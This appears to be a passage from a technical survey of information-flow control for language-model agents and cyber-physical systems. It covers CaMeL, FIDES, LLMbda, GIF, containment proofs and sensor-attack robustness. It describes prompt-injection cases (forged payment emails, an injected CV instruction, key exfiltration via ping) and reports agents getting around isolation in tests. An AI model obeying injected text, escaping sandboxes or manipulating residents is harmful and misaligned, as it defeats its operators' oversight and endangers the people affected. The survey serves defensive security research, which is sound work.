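An AI that submits nothing does not gain a fifth option, because the result is 18, which is already one of the four. A separate error state would have been a fifth. The guarantees cover the controller's variables, not the temperature in flat 2.

The AI still decides which of the four setpoints to request, and it can do so on any basis, including the weather, a coin toss or what the tenant will like least. The engineers should therefore assume that each day it will choose the worst setpoint the specification allows. If 16 °C is unacceptable in a frost, the specification has to exclude it on those nights and allow only the other three.

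With so few choices, the engineers can simulate each one before midnight, which was impossible with 2^72 schedules. But the choices accumulate at two bits a day, giving 16,384 possible sequences in a week and 2^730 in a year, and their combined effect is harder to determine than the effect of a single choice. The walls hold heat from one day to the next, so even a proof about a single night has to cover every starting temperature that earlier choices could have produced in the flat.

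## Information-flow enforcement around language-model agents

In the heating example, the AI submits one setpoint a day, which a small gate checks. Many AI systems now act far more often and in more ways. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests, which are called tool calls. Suppose the building's owner sets up an agent that reads the tenants' emails each evening, requests a setpoint through the gate, pays the building's bills and posts messages on the wall panels. Someone can then send an email containing an instruction, such as "pay the repair deposit into this account". An attack that gets the model to obey an instruction in text it should only have read is called a prompt injection.

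### Why labels spread to everything

Labels seem well suited to controlling information flow around language-model agents. For an agent that reads email and makes payments, the owner's instructions are labeled trusted, the emails are labeled untrusted, and the payment tool accepts only trusted arguments. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which uses one pair of labels for integrity and another for confidentiality.

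But label rules help little with a language model, as with small neural networks. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token from everything before it. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any input token may therefore influence any output token. Under Denning's rule for combining labels, one untrusted email in the input makes the model's whole answer untrusted, even if most of it follows from the owner's instructions.

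The answer then becomes part of the model's input at the next step, so the agent stays untrusted. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this permanently blocks an agent's later work after it reads one unvetted document. Biba's policy had the same drawback when the heater program dropped to "low" after reading the schedule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open research problem how to separate the influences of different sources inside a model. Most systems avoid the problem by controlling what each model reads.

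### Separating planning from reading

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model reads only trusted text and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but cannot call tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write a program from the user's request. For a boiler repair, the program might be:

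```
invoice := read_email("boiler repair");
account := quarantined("find the account number", invoice);
pay(account, 200)
```

The email cannot add a line to this program, because the privileged model writes the program before anything opens the email. But it still supplies the account number. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes this attack, in which the agent follows the right plan but pays the wrong account. To guard against such attacks, CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks the record, so the payment tool can refuse an account number that came from an email.

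Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, keeps one label covering everything the planning model has read so far. It checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments. It can also hide untrusted values from the planning model, so reading an email doesn't have to make the whole plan untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with prompt injections. Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework for developers in May 2026, as the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes.

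Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examined what FIDES and CaMeL guarantee. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but it covers only one fixed agent loop, which can use any tools. Its confidentiality guarantee does not cover implicit flows. FIDES also has an option to let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, but its designers left this option off in their own tests. CaMeL can run whatever program the model writes, but it has no comparable theorem.

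Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. The first is a version of Fenton's program, which works because CaMeL does not relabel a variable when it skips an assignment to it. The second comes from the ordinary Python loop that surrounds CaMeL's monitored interpreter and starts a new attempt when one fails. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and enough attempts can leak the whole secret.

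### A theorem for every agent in one language

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A program in LLMbda can send text to a model, receive an answer, clear the conversation, or make a temporary copy of it for a side task. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of its messages. If the model answers with code, the code runs under the conversation's label. LLMbda also stops a program from adding to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, because a skipped message could reveal information about the secret.

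A noninterference theorem for such a language has to account for random model outputs and for programs that never finish. Suppose two runs start with the same trusted data but different emails. Each run gives a probability distribution over the trusted results. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program never finishes. The theorem guarantees that there is one distribution, with a total of at most 1, that gives every result at least as much probability as either run does.

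For example, suppose the agent requests 20 °C with probability 0.5 and 18 °C with probability 0.3 after one email, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 after another. The larger probabilities for each result, 0.6 and 0.3, add up to 0.9. This is no more than 1, so the condition holds, and runs that never finished could account for the whole difference. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 after one email and 0.3 and 0.7 after the other, the larger ones would add up to 1.4 and the condition would fail. When both runs always finish, the condition requires identical distributions. Otherwise, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities can be no more than the average chance of not finishing. In the first example, half the sum is 0.1 and the average chance is 0.2.

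The proof constructs the single distribution by changing how programs run. As soon as a computation's label becomes one that the observer may not see, the modified interpreter skips the computation and returns an empty value. Three facts complete the proof:

- Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because a skipped computation can no longer stop the program from finishing.
- Two starting points that look the same to the observer give exactly the same distribution, because the interpreter skips every computation in which they could differ.
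- The probabilities in that distribution add up to at most 1.

Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. The proof is about the same interpreter that calls the model. The theorem covers any model whose answer probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. Like the theorem of Volpano and colleagues, it does not rule out untrusted text stopping a program from finishing.

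LLMbda also has an endorse command, because without exceptions no agent could pay a bill using details from an email. The theorem that covers endorsement protects only confidentiality, by guaranteeing that endorsing untrusted data cannot make a secret public. Once a program has endorsed data, the theorem does not guarantee integrity, the property that limits what an AI output can affect. A program that never endorses anything keeps the full guarantee, provided the engineers label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The theorem also treats tools and data sources as parts of the program, whereas real mailboxes and banks are outside it.

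### Two attacks in 1,296 runs

To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. The model first practises its plan in an artificial environment, and the agent then runs the finished plan on the real data. The plan may contain endorsements, but the model has to choose them before it reads any outside data. The test ran three models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each task and three repetitions of each attack, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

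In the two attacks that succeeded, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label that records only the source is the same for a genuine payment request and a forged one in the same file. Without endorsement, the payment tool's check blocks both.

The test is weaker evidence for the labels than its total of 1,296 runs suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance would generally defeat it without any labels. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successes.

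Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. The table below gives their figures for the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, with two other systems for comparison. TypeGuard type-checks Haskell programs written by the agent. SPA, by Girrens and Wang, makes a complete plan for each request and checks the plan's labels before running any tool.

| System and test | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
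|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking tasks | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, banking tasks | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| TypeGuard, workplace messaging tasks | 15 of 21 (71%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In every row, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by 43% to 47%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to plans that pass untrusted tool results to protected actions, which many legitimate tasks require. The CaMeL figures are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, each repeated three times. The 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends almost 27 percentage points in each direction.

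The security benefit of CaMeL's checks was harder to see. Across the completed attacked runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Most of the protection on this test came from separating planning from reading. That may not hold against an attacker who designs an email to supply a bad value to a good plan, the kind of attack the checks are meant to stop.

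Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 65% to 75% of the tasks when there was no attack. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement for two of the models, the models' completion rates fell from 75% to 63% and from 65% to 54%. Endorsement therefore recovers some of the lost usefulness, but the integrity guarantee stops where endorsement is used.

Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, recovers in another way, by having a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted document. The copy may return only an answer from a fixed list, and the main agent's label stays the same. APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, although its tests differed from CaMeL's. APPA guarantees that every exception is authorised and logged, which Kravchenko and colleagues distinguish from general noninterference. A malicious document can still make the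 copy return a false answer from the list, such as "paid" for an unpaid bill.

Similar methods can protect secrets from people who question an agent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that a model cannot reliably enforce privacy while reading the conversation that an attacker is using to mislead it. Their system, FlowSeal, runs outside the model and checks every attempt to write or share data. It limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But FlowSeal uses a separate language-model call to decide whether a text reveals a protected record, so no proof covers that part of the check.

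### Measuring influence instead of forbidding it

GIF, by Štorek and colleagues, instead measures how much each passage influences a model's output. A model turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF defines the flow from a passage in terms of small random noise U, with variance τ, hypothetically added to that passage's embeddings. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much the next token Y would reveal about the noise. It is zero only if Y is independent of the noise.

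Computing this quantity exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses a simpler one:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly noise in each direction changes the next-token probabilities. Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches zero, where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes near the given prompt.

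In one example, an agent screening job applicants was instructed to require five years' experience. One applicant's CV showed much less and contained an injected instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, which the agent followed. GIF attributed 82 bits of flow to the injected instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

The theorem is much weaker than noninterference because it covers only small changes around one prompt. An attacker who rewrites an email makes a large change, so a low score for the current email does not show that a different email would have had little effect. In that respect, GIF is more like Tschantz and colleagues' experiments than a proof about every possible input.

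In practice, GIF selects the most influential passages and gives them to another language model, which decides whether to allow the action. No theorem covers that decision. Across the tests, the model's detection performance with the selected passages was 0.97 to 1.22 times its performance with the full record. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, this approach used as little as 27% of the tokens.

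GIF also detected a partly successful attack that the AgentDojo benchmark had counted as a failure. An injected instruction told an agent to send a particular text to an attacker's address, and the agent sent a different text there. GIF traced 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection. Counts of successful attacks, including those above, can therefore miss some of an attacker's influence.

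### Untrusted text or an untrusted model

Most of these systems limit what untrusted text can do through a model. Their noninterference proofs compare runs with the same model and different untrusted inputs. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the plan, while an attacker varies the text that both read. Most of the agents it finds insecure can make an injected tool call that the reference agent cannot. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, lets the protected model be any function of what it has seen. But its Lean proof compares two runs in which the untrusted memory differs and the model's view stays the same.

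These mechanisms don't confine a model that itself chooses a harmful action. In LLMbda, the answer to a trusted prompt counts as trusted, so if the model writes the wrong account number directly into its plan, the payment tool's label check accepts it. The type rules likewise accepted the AI-written line `door := 0`. Girrens and Wang explicitly say that SPA does not defend against failures of the model's alignment.

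If the engineers labeled the prompt itself untrusted, everything the model returned would be untrusted too. The payment tool would then reject any call that separate, trusted code had not endorsed, so the engineers would again need a gate to check each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security in the surrounding system, whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims.

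### Proving the software around the model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn that idea into a theorem. They verify the agentic framework, the ordinary software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and declare the model as a procedure with no body. This declaration specifies only the type of value the procedure returns, so a proof must hold for every value of that type, regardless of the model's training, ability or intentions.

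At each step, the framework starts in state s, receives an action a, emits an event e and moves to state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. If the framework refuses an action, it emits an event that has no effect. The proof uses a simple abstract model of the framework and a more detailed model of how it operates, and it has two premises:

- Every step of the abstract model satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
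- The initial states of the two models correspond, and the abstract model can match every step of the detailed one with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. Whenever the abstract step satisfies its policy, the matching detailed step does too.

Under the theorem's premises, every step of the detailed model satisfies the policy, whatever strategy the AI uses. The proof takes any run of the detailed model and builds an abstract run alongside it, one step at a time, using the same actions. The second premise guarantees that a matching step always exists. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so the abstract run is safe. By the second premise, the detailed run is then safe too.

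This resembles the unwinding proof, but it guarantees only that every event in a run is permitted. It does not compare runs in which the AI acts differently, so it does not establish noninterference. For the flats, a policy could permit one setpoint request a day, sent only to the gate. The theorem would then guarantee that the agent's software sends no other requests to the controller. Whether a permitted request could delay the fire door depends on the controller, so the building also needs the unwinding proof for separate queues.

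### PocketFlow and an empty list

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of connected tasks. Its interface has four types of action. The policy permits file reads only inside a chosen folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and further steps only up to a fixed limit. Dafny verified each path between tasks in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

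This policy limits what the proof guarantees, because it checks a tool's name but not what the agent does with the tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run the network command `ping` without asking the user. A prompt injection made the agent send secret keys to an attacker inside the address lookup that `ping` performs. If `ping` were on PocketFlow's approved list, the policy would permit the same call. The theorem also allows policies that check a tool's arguments, but someone has to write them.

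A language model that writes a specification after reading the code might just describe what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety condition without access to the code. Before the final proof, they also checked that the specification was well formed and that verification failed both when they removed most of the proof's content and when they introduced a plausible error into it.

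To test the value of hiding the code, they also let the model see it. One of the two example agents looked up documents, and its code recorded each one in a list called `docs_read`. The template for the safety condition had no such field. It had a list called `tool_calls`, with the condition that every entry must be on the approved list:

for every j with 0 ≤ j < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools

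Without access to the code, the model used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents, so the proof showed that the agent read only approved ones. With access, it correctly distinguished documents from tool calls and left `tool_calls` empty. The condition was then true because the list had no entries to violate it. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny verified it, although it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

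Hiding the code helped here only because the model reused a field meant for something else. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety condition applies to at least one event that can occur. The finding comes from a single example, but it matters for any AI-written specification, because a person who sees only "verified" cannot tell a useful condition from one that applies to nothing. For the flats, the equivalent would be a proof that every recorded fire-door command is safe when the model never records any.

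### Effect exclusivity

The theorem covers events in a model of the framework. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem does not apply to what the agent sends that way. The theorem also does not cover bugs in Python or the operating system, timing, or the hardware beneath the interface. The trusted base includes the parser that turns the language model's text into actions, the policy, and Dafny.

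Dafny cannot check effect exclusivity because that is a claim about how the software is installed and connected, and such claims can fail. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that, in internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can do.

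They argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action that any model could choose. It is less clearly true of effect exclusivity, because a more capable model is better at finding a path around the interface. For example, a proof that the agent can send only setpoint requests gives little protection if the agent can discover the controller's maintenance password and connect another way.

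Effect exclusivity can also hold without being very useful. If the interface includes a tool that runs any command on the computer, every command passes through the interface, but a policy that permits the tool permits almost anything. Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. An interface that offers only four setpoints is about as narrow as a useful one can be.

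Messages to people are harder to restrict in this way. The policy can limit which wall panels the agent writes to, how often and at what length. But Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their method, because detecting them requires interpreting what a message means. If the agent posts "The fire door sticks in cold weather, so please wedge it open", the software has emitted one permitted event, and the proof remains correct even if a tenant wedges the door open.

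## Noninterference in systems with continuous physics

The proofs about the building's controller cover flat 2's heater setting, but not the flat's temperature. No program sets that temperature directly, and heat passes through the wall from flat 1 whatever the software does. A proof about the temperature needs a model of a hybrid system, in which step-by-step computer control interacts with continuously changing physical quantities.

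### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program describes such a system as a loop. In each pass the controller acts, and then the physical quantities follow differential equations until the controller acts again. The language has few parts:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| x := * | set x to any real number |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true |
| α; β | run α, then β |
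| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | repeat α any number of times |
| x′ = e & Q | let x change at the rate e for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

For the flats, let T1 and T2 be the two indoor temperatures and T0 the outdoor temperature, with time in hours. Flat 1's heater can warm the flat by 12 degrees an hour, and flat 2's heater gives a fixed amount, h2. One pass of the loop is:

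```
setting := 20;
if T1 < setting then h1 := 12 else h1 := 0;
t := 0;
T1′ = h1 - 0.1(T1 - T2) - 0.4(T1 - T0),
T2′ = h2 - 0.1(T2 - T1) - 0.4(T2 - T0),
t′ = 1  &  t <= 1/60
```

Here a prime marks a rate of change, not a second copy of a variable. The flats exchange heat at 0.1 per hour, so flat 2 gains half a degree an hour through the wall when it is 5 degrees cooler than flat 1. Each flat loses heat outdoors at 0.4 per hour. The condition on t makes the controller act at least once a minute.

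Engineers state requirements for hybrid programs in differential dynamic logic, or dL, where [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. The physical phase can stop at any moment up to its limit, so "every possible run" also covers the moments between control steps. The theorem prover KeYmaera X supports proofs in dL. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) models each hybrid program in Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, as a function from a state to the set of states the program can reach from it.

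### Matching runs with and without an attack

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked what attackers can do if they control some of a machine's sensors. Their models use two variables for each measured quantity. For a car's speed, v_p is the physical speed, which follows the laws of physics, and v_s is the speed the controller reads. A working sensor performs v_s := v_p in every pass. To model an attack, they replace that assignment with v_s := * and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The proof then holds however the attacker manipulates the sensor, because * can assign any value in any pass.

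They next choose a set H of high-integrity variables, which the attacker must not affect. Two programs are H-equivalent if every run of either one has a matching run of the other. For a run with states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₖ is the state after k passes, the other program must have a run r₀, r₁, …, rₙ such that

sₖ(x) = rₖ(x) for every variable x in H and every k from 0 to n.

If the original program and the attacked one are H-equivalent, the high-integrity state is robust to the attack.

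In Xiang and colleagues' example, a self-driving car has a thermometer in its cabin. The controller adjusts the cabin heating according to the thermometer's reading, and separately decides whether to brake or accelerate. An attacker who controls the thermometer can make the passengers very uncomfortable. But for every run with false readings, there is a run with true readings in which the car has the same speed after every pass.

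They also define a weaker property, robust safety, which requires the attacked system to meet a given safety condition if the original system does. An attacker may influence a robustly safe system as long as the influence never breaks the condition. A system that was unsafe before the attack is robustly safe by definition, so the property is useful only alongside other evidence of safety.

### Proving the match part by part

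One way to prove H-equivalence is to examine only the part of the program that the attack changes. If A is H-equivalent to B, C is H-equivalent to D, and H contains every variable that C and D read, then "A; C" is H-equivalent to "B; D". A similar rule covers loops. If a proof shows that the attacked controller sends the same commands to the brakes as the original, nobody has to analyse the physics, because the same equations start from the same values.

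Xiang and colleagues applied this to anti-lock brakes, which release a wheel when it turns too slowly for the speed of the car. Earlier researchers had shown that a small electromagnet near the wheel-speed sensor can feed it a false signal. In the model, the car starts at a speed of 100, and the wheel must not lock while the speed is above 25. The brakes are not robustly safe with one sensor. With three sensors, the controller uses the first reading if it equals the second or third, and otherwise uses the second. If only one sensor gives a false reading, this vote always returns the true speed, so the voting step is equivalent to the original. The rules then extend this result to the whole system.

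That proof relies on two working sensors giving exactly the same number. Real sensors are slightly noisy, so their three readings would almost never be equal, and this controller would nearly always use the second one. An attacker could exploit that. A practical vote has to accept readings that are close together, so the attacked run matches the original only approximately.

Their next case was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the plane's angle to the airflow was too steep. In two fatal crashes, a failed sensor triggered it repeatedly. Existing methods could not prove the aircraft safe, so Xiang and colleagues left the flight dynamics and the safety condition unspecified and modelled only how MCAS uses the plane's two angle sensors. The original design, which relies on only one of them, is not robustly safe. They report a proof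 that it becomes robustly safe if the software compares the sensors and substitutes zero when they disagree.

The argument for this result works only when one sensor is false at a time. The paper's model already lets one sensor return any value before the attack begins. If the attack then replaces the other sensor's value, as the paper's definition allows, both can report the same false angle and pass the comparison. Even with only one false sensor, the attacker can cause a disagreement and so choose when the software receives a zero. The attacked run has a matching unattacked run only because the model also allows a sensor to fail without an attack.

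### Running two physical systems side by side

When the attack affects many parts of a program, Xiang and colleagues use self-composition, which combines two copies of the program, one under attack and one not. Physics complicates this in two ways. A model may let the driver choose freely between braking and accelerating, and if the driver brakes in one copy and accelerates in the other, the two vehicles would soon be far apart even with perfect sensors. The physical phase can also last longer in one copy than in the other. Their combined program therefore makes each high-integrity choice once and uses it in both copies. It runs the two controllers one after the other, then runs both sets of differential equations together for the same length of time.

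For the car, the proof assumes that the copies start with equal positions and speeds, and shows that these are equal after every pass. KeYmaera X verified this for the cabin thermometer and for a harder version in which the thermostat and the accelerator share a communication bus that carries one message per pass. The shared bus resembles the building's single queue, where heater commands delayed the fire door. The car avoids such delays by giving new acceleration commands priority, so the bus carries a temperature message only when the acceleration is not changing.

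Sharing the choices makes the result stronger than H-equivalence, which requires only that some matching run exists. Suppose the thermometer secretly determines when the car brakes, but the original model allows braking at any time. Every attacked run then has a match, even though the thermometer controls the brakes. Self-composition requires a match under the same choices. Engineers must still ensure that the shared choices are independent of the attacker, and Xiang and colleagues say that a self-driving car's decisions need a more detailed model for this reason.

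### An AI output in the sensor's place

Xiang and colleagues wrote about sensors, and noted that their approach also covers actuators, the devices that carry out a controller's commands. Using it for an AI output is a step beyond their work, but a small one. In the program for the flats, we replace "setting := 20" with:

```
setting := *; ?(16 <= setting & setting <= 23)
```

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses the same pattern, an arbitrary assignment followed by a test, for choices restricted by a formula. The proof then covers every value in the range in every pass, so it covers every schedule and any AI-written program that can only change the setting. If each altered run matches the run with a constant 20 °C under the same outside conditions, the runs under any two schedules must also match each other. The schedule then cannot affect the variables in H in the model.

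In a hybrid program, a failed test ends the run, so the proof doesn't cover a setting of 30. This is legitimate only if a real gate rejects such a setting before the heater receives it. For self-composition, Xiang and colleagues similarly require that if the original program can continue with one low-integrity input, it can continue with every other. Otherwise the combined program could stop whenever either copy did, and the proof would omit the cases in which the attacker had done something unusual.

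The proof for the controller with separate queues succeeds when H contains the fire door's position, but fails when H contains flat 2's temperature, because T1 appears in the equation for T2.

### A smart grid that reveals a full battery

Physical quantities can also leak secrets. Bohrer and Platzer (2018), in *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow*, found an example in FREEDM, a research design for a local power grid. Their model has two neighbouring transformers, each connected to a household, a renewable energy source and a battery. If one transformer has spare power and the other is short, power flows from the first to the second. The batteries absorb any remaining surplus or cover any remaining shortfall, and the main grid takes over when a battery cannot.

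The attacker sees the time and the exact flow of power to or from the main grid. The private quantities include each battery's charge. An earlier model described FREEDM as a sequence of events and assumed that attackers could observe neither time nor exact physical quantities. Bohrer and Platzer then proved a leak which that model missed, in which the flow to the main grid can reveal that a battery is full. In their comparison, power can flow on the main grid's line immediately if the battery is full, whereas a half-full battery would handle that power itself. A fully charged battery is more prone to overheat and explode, so the leak could help someone choose a target.

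The logic dHL extends dL with names for states, so one formula can refer to two runs at once. The security condition is nondeducibility, which requires starting states that agree on the public quantities to allow the same public results. A dHL formula that contains no abstract symbols can be translated into dL, but the length of the translation can grow with the square of the formula's length. Self-composition also tends to separate a program statement from its copy, whereas the rules of dHL let a person compare the two runs one statement at a time.

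Bohrer and Platzer repair the leak by allowing the controller to use the main grid even when the battery has room. They prove the repair correct by taking any run and choosing values for demand and generation at both transformers that produce the same public flow from a different battery charge. Only the battery controller needed this change, and the part that moves power between transformers could stay deterministic. The real controller has to make this extra choice too, for example at random, because the implementation can lose nondeterminism that exists only in the model.

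Like the coin in flat 2's heating, the repair hides influence without removing it, so it is a poor model for confining an AI. Hiding influence can also make an attack harder to detect. The FREEDM project's own report, *Distributed Grid Integration*, recommends redundant measurements so that one part of the grid can deduce the state of another and detect when it has been compromised.

### Two flats with a shared wall

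The simplest way to check a hybrid system is to extend the label rules for programs to differential equations. If an untrusted variable appears on the right side of an equation, the variable on the left must be untrusted too. *Detecting Security Leaks in Hybrid Systems with Information Flow Analysis* (Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) did this for models in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool, and applied it to FREEDM and a gas pipeline. Checking time grows linearly with the size of the model. But the rules ignore the size of an effect, so they reject the two flats whether the exchange rate is 0.1 per hour or a billionth of that. They even reject an expression that multiplies the untrusted variable by zero.

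Even a change of a billionth of a degree would violate noninterference. Two objects at different temperatures exchange some heat unless the insulation between them is perfect, so a proof of exact noninterference between neighbouring rooms usually has to assume something false. It is more useful to ask how much flat 2 can change.

Consider two runs with the same weather, the same heating in flat 2 and the same starting temperature there. Let D1 be the difference between flat 1's temperatures in the two runs, and D2 the difference between flat 2's. Subtracting one run's equation for T2 from the other's removes the heating and the outdoor temperature, which are equal in both:

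D2′ = 0.1(D1 − D2) − 0.4 D2 = 0.1 D1 − 0.5 D2.

Suppose D1 is always between −5 and 5 degrees. If D2 ever reached 1, its rate of change would be at most 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so it could not rise any further. The same argument works at −1. Flat 2's temperatures therefore never differ by more than

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) × 5 = 1 degree.

This is a self-composition proof with "equal" replaced by "within 1 degree". It covers every schedule that keeps the difference in flat 1 within 5 degrees, including any that an AI designs to disturb the neighbour.

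With a constant difference of 5 degrees in flat 1, the difference in flat 2 after t hours is D2 = 1 − e^(−t/2), which is 0.63 degrees after two hours and 0.98 after eight. Once flat 1's temperatures are equal again, the difference in flat 2 halves about every 1.4 hours, so repeated schedules can't make it grow without limit. Storing heat in the wall would slow these changes but would not raise the 1-degree limit. If flat 1's temperature could differ by the full 7 degrees between the lowest and highest settings, the limit would be 1.4 degrees.

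The engineers don't need to know the exchange rate exactly. If it is c per hour, D2 can't rise above 1 as long as 5c − (c + 0.4) is at most zero, which is true for every c up to 0.1. Formulas in dL can also contain unspecified functions, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains that a formula is valid only if it is true for every choice of those functions. One proof can therefore cover a range of buildings, although someone has to measure the wall to confirm that this building is in the range.

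### Published measures of physical influence

Researchers have proposed several other numbers for the amount of influence, and these can give very different impressions of the same system.

*Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa, 2017) counts the different values that an attacker can force a physical quantity to have after k control cycles. If the count is above 1, the attacker has some influence. The main example has two leaking water tanks and one hose. The controller fills tank 1 if its reading is low, fills tank 2 if only tank 2's reading is low, and closes the hose if neither is low. An attacker who falsifies tank 2's reading can empty or overfill only tank 2. An attacker who falsifies tank 1's reading can empty or overfill tank 1, and can also empty tank 2 by making the controller send all the water to tank 1.

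To prevent this, they changed the controller so that the tanks take turns when both readings are low. They argue informally that the attacker can then no longer empty tank 2, provided the hose delivers at least as much as both tanks lose together. This condition is too weak. If tank 1 loses 1 litre per cycle, tank 2 loses 3 and the hose supplies 4, the condition holds. But tank 2 gets 4 litres every second cycle and loses 6 in the same time, so it still runs dry. The hose has to supply at least twice tank 2's loss.

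The count is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. Suppose the AI chooses each day whether to keep flat 1 at 17 or 22 °C. After k days there can be 2^k possible temperatures in flat 2, over a billion after a month, but all of them are within 1 °C of each other.

Another approach measures how easily an operator could detect the influence. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2016) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the sensor readings under attack with the normal readings and divides the divergence by the number of readings. The result is zero exactly when probabilistic noninterference holds. In a system without noise, any detectable effect, however small, makes it infinite.

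For flat 2, suppose a thermometer has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A constant shift of 1 degree then makes the measure 1² / (2 × 0.5²) = 2 per reading. Weerakkody and colleagues relate this number to the best possible detector, whose false-alarm rate can eventually fall by a factor of about e², or 7.4, with each reading while it still catches a fixed share of attacks. A thermometer ten times as accurate would raise the measure from 2 to 200, although the flat would be no colder. If nobody measures flat 2, the schedule can cool it without changing any reading, and the measure is zero.

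*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) compares an attacker's influence on a system with the system's distance from danger. In one example, a machine heats up by 1 degree a minute. A controller checks it at least once a minute and, if it is above 100 degrees, cools it by half a degree a minute. Starting from 100, the temperature never exceeds 101, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees below the safety limit of 105. If an attacker can shift the thermometer reading by up to 0.3 degrees, the machine can reach 101.3 and the margin shrinks to 3.7. Robustness is the ratio of the two margins, 3.7/4 = 0.925. A value of 1 would mean no loss of safety, and zero or less would mean that the attacker may be able to cause harm.

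Finding the exact margins can be hard, so they also define a distance between the original and attacked systems. If every state the attacked system can reach is within d of one that the original can reach, the attack reduces the margin by at most d. They apply this to a car whose speed sensor could be wrong by 1 metre per second. A cautious controller keeps the car at least 2 metres from an obstacle when the sensor is accurate, and the attack can reduce that margin by at most 1.5 metres, so the car keeps at least a quarter of it.

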